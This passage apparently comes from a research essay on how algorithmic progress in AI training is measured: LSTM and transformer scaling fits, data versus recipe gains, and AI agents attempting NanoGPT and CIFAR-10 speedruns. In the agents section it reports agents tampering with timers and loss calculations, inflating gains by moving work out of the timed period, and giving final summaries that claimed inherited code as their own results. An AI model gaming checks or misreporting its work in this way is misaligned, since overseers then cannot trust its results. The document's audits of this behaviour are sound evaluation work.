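The earlier cases also had reference algorithms, AlexNet for ImageNet and a GPT-2-style transformer for the NanoGPT speedrun. The rates in this literature may differ so much partly because they were measured against different reference algorithms. A forecaster who multiplies one of these rates by the expected growth in compute also risks counting the same growth twice, if the rate came from a period when rising compute was increasing the gain.

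### How far the fitted lines can be trusted

The experiments were small, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their lines only to points at or above 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the LSTM's exponent seems to be based on about one order of magnitude of compute. Even the 29-fold gain appears to be an extrapolation, because by the fitted formula the LSTM would need more than 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to reach the loss used in that comparison.

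Epoch AI describes the step from these runs to the largest modern budgets as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The claim that a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is over 1,000 times more efficient than an LSTM requires extending the LSTM's line even further, to more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, eight orders of magnitude past the largest run. The published error on the exponent, 0.001, measures how well the line fits the points, not whether it stays straight beyond them.

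Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. If the lines keep their measured position at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain at 2023 budgets ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If only the exponents change and the lines can shift from that position, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so this qualitative claim is much safer than the 3,360-fold figure.

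Tuning could change the exponents themselves. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by an independent study that used the same tokenizer and similar data. The LSTM's exponent is harder to check because very little work has been published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers instead of one, which did worse, and removed dropout, which lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might still find settings that let LSTMs scale better, and note that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers.

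Research on optimizers shows how much an under-tuned baseline can distort such comparisons. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimizers with equal care. Earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, and many of these shrank once AdamW was tuned as carefully as the other optimizers.

However, the comparison also leaves out some real progress, because the LSTM used AdamW, a modern tokenizer and a modern step-size schedule, none of which a researcher had in 2012. The training sequences were also only 128 tokens long. Transformers may be better than recurrent networks at using long contexts, in which case longer sequences would have widened the gap.

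The result applies to the older LSTM but not to every network that reads text one token at a time. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Their xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, reached a lower loss than a dense transformer at every budget they compared. Most of their sequences were 8,192 tokens long, which favours the xLSTM because the compute needed for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length. Some of the team work for NXAI, a company that develops the design. Still, their budgets reach hundreds of thousands of times those of Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs, and the results give no sign that recurrence itself must fall behind.

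### What one small scale can measure

A speedrun measures the gain f(C) at a single compute budget C, which is enough if the gain is constant. Otherwise, the record doesn't show whether the gain grows or shrinks with compute, or how fast. A contest held at 10¹⁵ FLOPs would have measured a gain of about 7-fold from switching from LSTMs to transformers. That is a useful improvement, but it would have given little indication of the larger gain that the fitted lines predict for large models.

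The NanoGPT speedrun could not have measured either of the two large gains. Its baseline was already a transformer, and its main track fixes the approximate size of the network. Even without that limit, switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule would save almost no compute at the baseline's budget of 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year therefore covers only the remaining kinds of improvement, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be small and nearly constant. It may be quite a good estimate for those improvements, but no single correction factor can convert it into a rate for the largest models.

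Other gains shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers, the family that includes Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, which is close to the size of the NanoGPT model, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. This is evidence against the suggestion that Muon's advantage grows with scale, and it implies that a speedrun can overstate as well as understate a technique's value to a large laboratory.

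Small contests can also lead entrants to reject good ideas. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOPs, and below that the LSTM would do better. The crossing point is an extrapolation, but Karpathy saw something similar with images, where a tiny vision transformer did worse than the 1989-style convolutional network. An entrant who tries a method that is better only at larger scales sees a slower time in the contest and drops it.

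The same selection may operate on the whole field. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress has favoured large scales, but they attribute this to what researchers looked for rather than to the nature of algorithms. Budgets were growing, so researchers had a reason to look for methods that work well at large budgets and the means to test them. Researchers who expect to stay at one scale look for different methods. By this account, speedrun entrants find small, roughly constant gains partly because the rules reward only such gains.

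Developers of large models deal with the problem by testing changes at several sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large configurations. The developers train the baseline on every rung and fit a scaling law to its loss. For each proposed change, they calculate how much compute the baseline would need to match the result, and they accept the change only if it saves compute reliably across the rungs. They also restrict the data on the small rungs to imitate the shortage in the final run, since a technique that depends on plenty of fresh text can look better in a small test than it will in that run.

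The NanoGPT contest has two tracks, at 124 million and 350 million parameters, which differ in compute by about a factor of eight if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the model. A gain that grew as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would more than double between them. Gundlach found slightly smaller gains on the larger track, so the speedrun's methods as a group show no such growth. Slower growth would be much harder to detect. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a modified architecture with an exponent of 0.1168 on FineWeb text, against 0.1113 for the standard one, and a similar difference on a second corpus. The resulting gain grows by only about 12% for every tenfold increase in compute. It would grow by about 11% between the two NanoGPT tracks, which differences in tuning could easily hide. Between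 10¹⁸ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, however, it would grow 2.5-fold.

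## What a fixed dataset leaves out: model recipes and text corpora from 2019 to 2025

Experiments with fixed training data do not measure gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained the model recipes of 2019 to 2025 on the public text collections of the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they found a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes.

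### Old recipes on new text, and new recipes on old text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han chose one published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function, initial weights and other settings. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, imitates GPT-2's training set and has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers selected pages with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

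Loss, which the NanoGPT contest uses to score models, would not work here because it depends partly on how closely the held-out text resembles a model's training data. A model trained on OpenWebText has an advantage on other OpenWebText pages. Testing each model on held-out text from its own corpus would not help, because some corpora are easier to predict than others. For example, a model trained and tested on one repeated sentence would reach a loss near zero but be useless.

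Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They repeated runs with different random seeds because the scores are noisier than loss.

| | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 3.6 |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.9 |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 | 3.9 |
| Product of the separate gains | about 44 | 1.88 | 5.5 |

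Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because gains multiply, comparing doublings is fairer, and by that measure data contributed 1.9 times as much.

The recipe gain of 1.24-fold a year is well below the NanoGPT speedrun's 1.6-fold at fixed data. Speedrun entrants tune every setting for one small model, whereas recipes such as OLMo 2 were designed for much larger models.

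### Why the joint gain is 15 and not 44

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. Their linear model of the test scores, in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points, explained 88% of the variance. But if the gains in compute were independent, they should multiply to 44 (12.0 × 3.7), which is three times the joint gain.

One possible reason is that the fit is measured in test points, while the gains are measured in compute. Small models score not far above chance on multiple-choice tests, and extra compute may raise their scores slowly at first and faster later. The points from recipes and data can therefore add up exactly even if the compute increases needed to match them do not multiply. But the curve would have to bend very sharply. If all the gains are read from one curve for the 2019 combination, the points that initially took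 a 3.7-fold increase in compute would later have to take only a 1.25-fold increase, from 12 times the original budget to 15.

The gains from recipes and data may also overlap, and an additive fit can easily hide that. Suppose the scores were proportional to the logarithm of compute, and consider only the four models that combine the oldest and newest recipes with the oldest and newest data. Separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 and a joint gain of 15 have base-10 logarithms of 1.08, 0.57 and 1.18. The best additive fit to those values and the baseline's zero explains 94% of their variance, even though the joint gain is only about a third of the product of the separate gains. A figure of 88% on a larger and noisier grid is therefore no evidence against an overlap of this size.

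A forecaster who wants the combined effect of better recipes and better data should use the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, because developers adopt both together. Multiplying the separate rates gives 1.88-fold a year, which overstates the total gain over six years by a factor of about three.

Because of the overlap, the split of credit also depends on which change comes first, as it did for ImageNet. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, changing the data first leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the recipes, while changing the recipe first leaves a factor of 4 for the data. On a logarithmic scale, data gets 92% of the credit in the first case and 52% in the second. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 72%.

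Someone who expects the supply of better data to run out needs to know how much improving recipes helps on data that is already good. Taken literally, the estimated gain of 1.25-fold over six years is less than 4% a year. That seems too low to believe, and it comes from dividing one noisy estimate by another, so the experiment gives little guidance on this question.

### Small models and enabling research

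Patel and Han doubt that better data would help big models as much. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may learn from almost anything. Heavy filtering also shrinks the corpus, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than training once on a larger collection of lower average quality. Large developers need especially large collections because they train some models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The extra training makes a smaller model, which costs less to run, good enough to use.

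The budgets were also too small to show the benefit of a bigger corpus. The Chinchilla rule, as usually read, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion tokens. If Patel and Han followed that rule, they didn't need to repeat data even with OpenWebText, which has 9 billion tokens. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the same rule calls for about 58 billion tokens, more than six passes through OpenWebText, and the newer corpora would gain an advantage from size as well as quality. The gain from data could therefore grow or shrink with scale.

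Tuning was also limited. The true recipe gain is below 3.7 if this hurt the old recipe more than the new one, and above 3.7 if it hurt the new recipe more.

Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, rather than by saving FLOPs at a given size. Millidge (2026) argues for this view in more detail in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*. Normalizing the vectors that attention compares (QK-norm) has little effect on a small model's loss, but without it, attention scores in large models can grow until training becomes unstable. Mixture-of-experts designs let developers add far more parameters to a model without using all of them for every token. The largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion.

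A compute-equivalent gain describes such methods poorly. The gain has no finite value at a size where the old recipe fails, yet the same method may save almost no compute at a size where both recipes work. Millidge suspects that most bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and compound as models grow, in which case experiments at several sizes might detect them early. Patel and Han's budgets span only two orders of magnitude and stop far below the sizes at which these failures matter most, so their experiment is compatible with the enabling view but doesn't test it. Training the GPT-2 recipe at 10²² FLOPs or more would be a better test.

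### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, had proposed a similar experiment a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). He suggested using equal compute to train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, and he was confident that the data would matter more than the recipe. He relies mainly on experience in the field and says that he presents no detailed evidence.

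Millidge's central example compares two families of open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training set-ups are nearly the same, yet Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. But part of the difference comes from compute. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, which means about 18 times as many FLOPs for models of equal size.

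Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child coached for an exam from birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 can probably still answer more questions than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which this kind of coaching doesn't cover. Laboratories also pay data-labelling companies for such coaching. Millidge puts the revenue of two of them, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

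Patel and Han's result supports the claim for small models and filtered web text. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or expert-written answers, which Millidge credits with much of the improvement in recent models. If those sources work as well as Millidge thinks, the experiment understates how much data contributes. If those sources work poorly, progress from data could slow once developers have filtered the web as well as they can.

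Other estimates of the data gain are of similar size but rest on weaker evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers Karpathy's nanochat, which can train a model to match GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The essay splits that 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster execution and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess, meant only to show that plausible factors can multiply to 600. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites reported efficiency gains of 6-fold to 9-fold from data curation, filtering and synthetic text, and argues that open projects should devote at least 80% of their development compute to data.

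Gundlach drew nearly the opposite lesson from the GPT-2 replications, concluding that how developers used their data mattered more than the data itself. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick plausible endings, with about a tenth of the training tokens that OpenAI is thought to have used. For the largest GPT-2, the saving was 3-fold to 4-fold. But OpenAI had probably trained on a small dataset many times over, while the replications used fresh text. OpenAI could have made much of the saving by collecting more text of the same quality, repeating less of it and choosing a better training length. Gundlach guesses that better text quality alone cut the tokens needed 2-fold to 4-fold.

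The disagreement is partly about what counts as data progress. Collecting more pages of the same kind changes the dataset, but deciding how long to train on it is part of the recipe. Patel and Han's experiment helps separate the two. If their models went through OpenWebText less than once, repetition can't explain the 12-fold gain, and better text must account for nearly all of it. That would be well above Gundlach's guess, unless the tests favoured the newer corpora.

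### How much depends on the tests

The tests may well have favoured the newer filters. Patel and Han acknowledge that their tests resemble the text these filters select. Curators who keep whatever improves test scores will tend to find text that resembles the tests, even if they never see the questions. Gundlach has the same worry about HellaSwag, one of the ten tests in OLMES. The educational web pages that Karpathy used may be unusually good preparation for that test rather than better training text in general.

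OLMES is not the most sensitive test of data improvements, though. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, from Ai2, compares billion-parameter models trained on an older and a newer data mix. Changing the data affected Ai2's OLMES-based scores much less than scores on another group's tests. Patel and Han might have measured a larger data gain with those other tests, but not if the tests were also proportionally more sensitive to extra compute, because the gain depends on the ratio between the two effects.

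Studies based on loss are likely to find a smaller role for data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that better data will improve benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but not necessarily the prediction of ordinary text. In an online debate about Millidge's essay, one participant noted that the algorithms tested in the LSTM and transformer experiments explained all but a factor of three of the estimated 22,000-fold gain, which seemed to leave little for data to explain. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the study, replied that they had never claimed data must fill the gap. Their measure uses loss, and nobody understands well how loss relates to performance on practical tasks.

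Models trained on different data can still be compared on the same held-out text, if its owner keeps it private and cares about predicting it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure for comparing developers' models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and has published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The models differed in compute, recipe and data, so the acceleration can't be attributed to any one of the three. A developer that added more code to its training data would also improve on this measure without getting better at predicting anything else.

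A useful check on Patel and Han's models would be to measure their loss on several kinds of text that none of the curators had selected for, such as novels, court records and forum posts. If the newer corpora gave a 12-fold gain there too, the improvement would be general. If the gain fell to 2-fold or 3-fold, most of the 12 would reflect preparation for a particular style of test. That might still be valuable, because developers want models that answer questions, but forecasters should not expect it to carry over to tasks that nobody has prepared data for. Millidge now seems fairly optimistic about generalization. In a discussion with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he called it unlikely that AI will excel only at what people have put into a benchmark or training environment, because models already generalize to some extent.

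### CIFAR-10 with outside images

Outside data has also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2018 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google reached an error rate of 1.5% by training only on the dataset's 50,000 training images, with an automated search for the best ways to alter them. A year later Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues, also at Google, reached 0.6% with BiT-L, a large network they trained on about 300 million labelled images from elsewhere and then adapted to CIFAR-10.

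BiT-L was a much larger network than a CIFAR-10 program normally uses, so its lower error wasn't due only to the extra images. Their effect is clearer in a second result. When Kolesnikov and colleagues adapted BiT-L with only ten CIFAR-10 images per class, 100 in total, it still reached 97.0% accuracy, three points above the speedrun target. Its ability to recognize cats, ships and the other classes must have come almost entirely from the extra images.

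A speedrun has to forbid entrants from loading a pretrained network before the clock starts. Otherwise they could beat 94% after a few weight updates on a handful of images, and the result would omit the FLOPs spent on the 300 million pretraining images. Brunborg's NanoGPT record already partly relies on earlier computation, since it uses hints from a table built from 37 billion tokens.

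## AI agents in the speedruns and the compute spent on search

Speedrun times leave out search compute, which is the compute used in the experiments that led to a recipe. Only rough figures exist for human entrants. Two prolific NanoGPT contributors told METR that they had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time, one for 18 records and the other for 8. That works out to between $170 and $500 per record, enough to pay for 140 to 420 full runs at the three-minute pace of early 2025, assuming $3 per H100-hour. They spent most of their working time on ideas that failed, which the contest's history doesn't list.

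In 2026 several groups had AI agents search for training recipes. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it edit the training code, start runs and read the results. The logs from these searches make it possible to compare the compute used to find a recipe with the compute the recipe saves.

### Sixty steps for 14,000 GPU-hours

In spring 2026 Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on the NanoGPT optimizer track, which counts optimizer steps instead of seconds. One agent was Codex running GPT-5.5, and the other was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Together they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result.

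A full run takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk by one of Prime Intellect's researchers. On eight chips, that is 2 to 2.7 GPU-hours. The search therefore used as much compute as 5,000 to 7,000 full runs. (The average run used only 1.4 GPU-hours, probably because the agents stopped many of them early.)

If a search costs S and the new recipe saves a fraction f of each run's cost c, the search pays for itself after

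n = S / (f × c)

runs. Here f is 60/2,990, or 2.0%, so each run saves about three GPU-minutes, and repaying 14,000 GPU-hours would take between 260,000 and 350,000 runs. Nobody needs that many copies of a 124-million-parameter model.

A single training run of size S/f, about 700,000 H200-hours or roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs at 40% utilization, could also save as much compute as the search used. Large developers train models with more compute than this. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as were used for Qwen3, takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, so a 2% saving would be more than six times the compute used by the search.

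That calculation assumes that the saving carries over to a model hundreds of times larger, which is doubtful given how much the advantage of Muon-like optimizers shrank between 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters in Wen and colleagues' experiments. It also assumes that each step takes as long as before, and the new optimizer would save no time if it made steps 2% slower.

Human entrants also contributed to the drop to 2,930 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the public archive of the trial, lists the best public record at the start as 3,225 steps. Human entrants had lowered it to 2,990 by the time of the agents' last session. Both agents could read the contest's open proposals, and their final recipes relied heavily on Contra-Muon, an optimizer variant that a human entrant had published during the trial. Claude Code found it only because Prime Intellect had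 restarted the agent, which then fetched the latest proposals.

About 20 of the final 60 steps came from removing parts of the recipe that turned out to be harmful. The agents tended to add components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or redirect the search. Running the agents also used 23.9 billion tokens, including cached ones, and the 14,000 GPU-hours don't include the compute for those tokens.

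### Cheaper searches and less-tuned starting points

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch experiment of March 2026 had a much better return. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. If both models used the same hardware, about 18 days of training at the larger size would save the two days used for search.

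The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Karpathy's agent worked on a 630-line program that had been tuned far less than the NanoGPT records. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same system on a company model and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments in one night.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, gives a second example on the optimizer track. This time, agents running 18 models had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days on eight H200s, or at most 1,670 GPU-hours. It made half of that progress on the first day. The result is 17% fewer steps than the baseline, but human entrants had already reached 2,600, so the agent's recipe would save nothing for anyone with access to the public record.

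To compare the cost of progress by agents and by people, METR gave agents up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, to improve the 78th record on the main NanoGPT track, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% speed-up.

| Search | Cost | Saving | Training that would repay it |
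|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | 14,000 H200-hours | 2.0% | 700,000 H200-hours |
| Prime Intellect, best attempt of August 2026 | 1,670 H200-hours | 17% over its baseline | 9,700 H200-hours |
| Karpathy's agent | 2 days | 11% | 18 days on the same hardware |
| Opus 4.8 in METR's test | $10,000 | 1.5% | $670,000 |
| Human NanoGPT contributors | $2,500 of labour | 1% | $250,000 |

The August row counts only the winning attempt. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued the most promising one after a day, so the full search used more compute.

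METR summarizes its comparison with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same speed-up. Agents are the cheaper choice only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 in human labour instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if the same gain costs $10,000.

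In most of METR's agent runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs. It expects a better set-up would reduce the cost without raising the maximum speed-up much.

### What audits took away

In July 2026 Fulcrum tested whether agents could beat the CIFAR-10 record of 1.98 seconds, set by Hiverge's program. It gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Only Fable succeeded. Its best program trains first on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and finally on the full 32 × 32. A convolution over a 24 × 24 image takes 56% as many operations as one over a full-size image. Training on less detailed images requires a slightly longer schedule, but the low-resolution steps are fast enough that total training time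 still falls.

Fable's gain over Hiverge was 22.0% on the clock shown to the agents during the test, but 7.6% after Fulcrum audited the code. Fulcrum discounted changes that moved work out of the timed period, and changes that made the measuring conditions more favourable without making training more efficient. In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the GPU code, but its final summaries were sometimes misleading about where the gains came from. In one, it listed parts of the Hiverge program it had started from as results of its own search.

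The other two models had to start from Jordan's older Muon program, and their measured gains of about 23% also overstate their progress. Fulcrum had lengthened that program's schedule to 10.5 epochs so that it would reliably reach 94% accuracy in a handful of test runs, and most of the gain came from shortening it again. Jordan's original trained for eight epochs, 24% fewer than Fulcrum's version, so these gains are not evidence that either model improved on the original.

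Chance can also produce apparent gains, and a longer search produces larger ones. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of the NanoGPT program in METR's test. If 650 equally good programs each get one noisy score, the best score will on average be about 3.1 standard errors better than the programs' true score. When a program seemed to set a new best, METR therefore reran it at least 40 times. In the reruns, the progress reported by two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared entirely.

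Some of the surviving gains were too narrow to be useful. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and about 50% of GPT-5.5's to be worth adopting. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, which has little use beyond this target. If only the accepted changes are counted, Opus 4.8's gain falls to 0.9%, and the training budget at which the search pays for itself rises from $670,000 to $1.1 million.

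A speedrun time found by automated search needs more checking than human entries used to get. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents could not edit, after earlier versions of the test had let agents tamper with both. Fulcrum counted each program's preparation work in its time and pooled results from many machines. Both groups also reran the old record alongside the new one.

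The official NanoGPT history already applies part of this method. In one case METR describes, the program holding the record had a logged time of 86.10 seconds but took 86.74 seconds when the next entrant reran it. The new program took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, so the maintainer subtracted the difference of 0.52 seconds from the old record and logged 85.58. The difference is more trustworthy than either time, and an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on differences.

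Counting steps avoids timing problems but not statistical ones. The baseline in Prime Intellect's August trial counts as 3,250 steps on the public leaderboard but 3,290 under the trial's own acceptance rule, which required the mean loss of eight runs to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. This slightly different rule changed the same recipe's step count by 40, two-thirds of the margin by which Claude Code had beaten the human record in May.

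### Memorized records

Contest programs are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Fulcrum found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could reproduce Jordan's airbench program from memory and that Fable could reproduce Hiverge's. If all three had started from an ordinary network, Fable would have reached the fastest time by recalling the fastest program.

METR ran into the same problem when it started agents from the 12th NanoGPT record, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named value embeddings, which a later record used. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records. METR discarded these runs and started again from the 78th record, set in March 2026. When asked, none of the models could describe any record after that one.

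A late starting point, however, leaves fewer improvements that agents can find easily, because earlier agents have already contributed to recent records. METR wants a starting point recent enough that the models' training data doesn't include the later improvements, but old enough that agents haven't already found the easy ones.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Meta, the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere, used old records deliberately. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the program behind one NanoGPT record and tries to match the next. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovers:

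(old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time).

For example, when the human record fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, an agent that reached 6.1 minutes would have recovered 51% of the speed-up. Without hints, agents recovered no more than 20% of the human speed-ups. Pseudocode of the improvement was the most useful hint, and the best combination of model and hints recovered about 46%. Results fell sharply when an agent had to build each step on its own previous program instead of the human one.

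Those models are now old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores do show that a description of the method was not enough for agents in 2025, because they also had to turn it into fast, working code. A high score today would be harder to interpret because a model could match the records either by understanding the hint or by remembering the program. The records and much of the discussion about them have been online for years.

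Even without internet access, agents may know published methods from their training data. Fable's 2,726 steps closed 82% of the gap between the August baseline and the human record, but the models differed in how recent their training data was, and Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology on a similar task, in which agents without internet access recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. The two tests had different starting points and time limits, and probably used different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

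### Research or tuning

A gain that is real and not memorized may still come from extensive tuning rather than a new idea. Of the first 77 NanoGPT records, four credit an AI system alongside a human. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, though one exposed a bug that people had missed for months, in which compiled code silently ignored a setting. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from four cases, since recent human records look similar and nobody has disclosed how much compute or human guidance the AI systems had.

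The maintainer described the agents' changes in METR's later test as "mostly fiddling with knobs". In its May trial, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check to push the agents toward more original work. Neither agent improved on the baseline under that rule, but they often tested a new optimizer without first retuning the step size for it, so some of the rejected ideas may have been good. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new methods is due to the models or the contest.

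Fable's success on CIFAR-10 falls between tuning and invention. Howard's group had used smaller images early in training to win ImageNet contests in 2018, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used the method. Four of Fable's five attempts came up with some version of it. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea in one attempt but wrongly assumed that Jordan's programs already included it, and never tested it. Many human records also borrowed a known technique, so Fable's contribution was normal by the contest's standards.

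The August trial suggests that experimental skill matters more than ideas for this kind of work. Almost all the models proposed the same improvements. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas after the recipe changed, and removed components that no longer helped. In 42 of roughly 100 attempts, the model found that the loss varies slightly between runs with the same random seed, and several models used this to design more sensitive comparisons. These skills would be useful in most experimental research.

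The ranking of the models is less certain than the difference between the best and the worst, because two attempts by the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared different control programs for the same models on this track and found that the choice of program made little difference compared with this variation between attempts.

Critics of Karpathy's experiment objected that AutoML, the automated search for network designs and settings, had done the same for years. Kahn notes that AutoML systems usually choose changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, without an agent that can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, one kind of AutoML, was far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The logs of the 2026 trials partly support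 both sides. The agents used much of their compute on sweeps that an older system could have run, but shrinking the training images or finding an ignored setting requires reading and changing the program.

The larger doubt is whether speedrun results apply to research without quick, automatic scoring. An agent in a speedrun learns within minutes whether a change worked, and a program can check the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) distinguishes such tasks from research projects in which people must judge whether the question and the answer are any good. Pretraining at the largest scale also has a measurable score, but METR notes that testing a new method there may cost millions of dollars. Speedrun results are better evidence about work that is cheap to test, such as making a trained model run faster.

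Agents have had mixed results on other tasks of this kind. *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) gives agents four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, and Vaughan reports that they sometimes succeed, but not reliably. In *Athanor* (2026), agents carried out post-training, the further training that shapes a language model's behaviour, for about $12,000 in GPU time and model use. The clearest remaining limit was the diversity of their ideas.

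Fulcrum points out that people have to do more work to define and check the goal as the task becomes more complex. Its CIFAR-10 test had one dataset, one chip and one number to improve, and people still had to regrade the results by hand. Training a leading language model offers many more ways to raise a score without making real progress, so this human work would grow along with the search compute.

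## Would progress continue if compute stopped growing? A forecast that rests on these rates

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of the accuracy gains on ImageNet to better algorithms and roughly the same share to compute. Some readers inferred from this that progress would continue at about half its speed even if compute stopped growing.

### The case that a freeze would only halve progress

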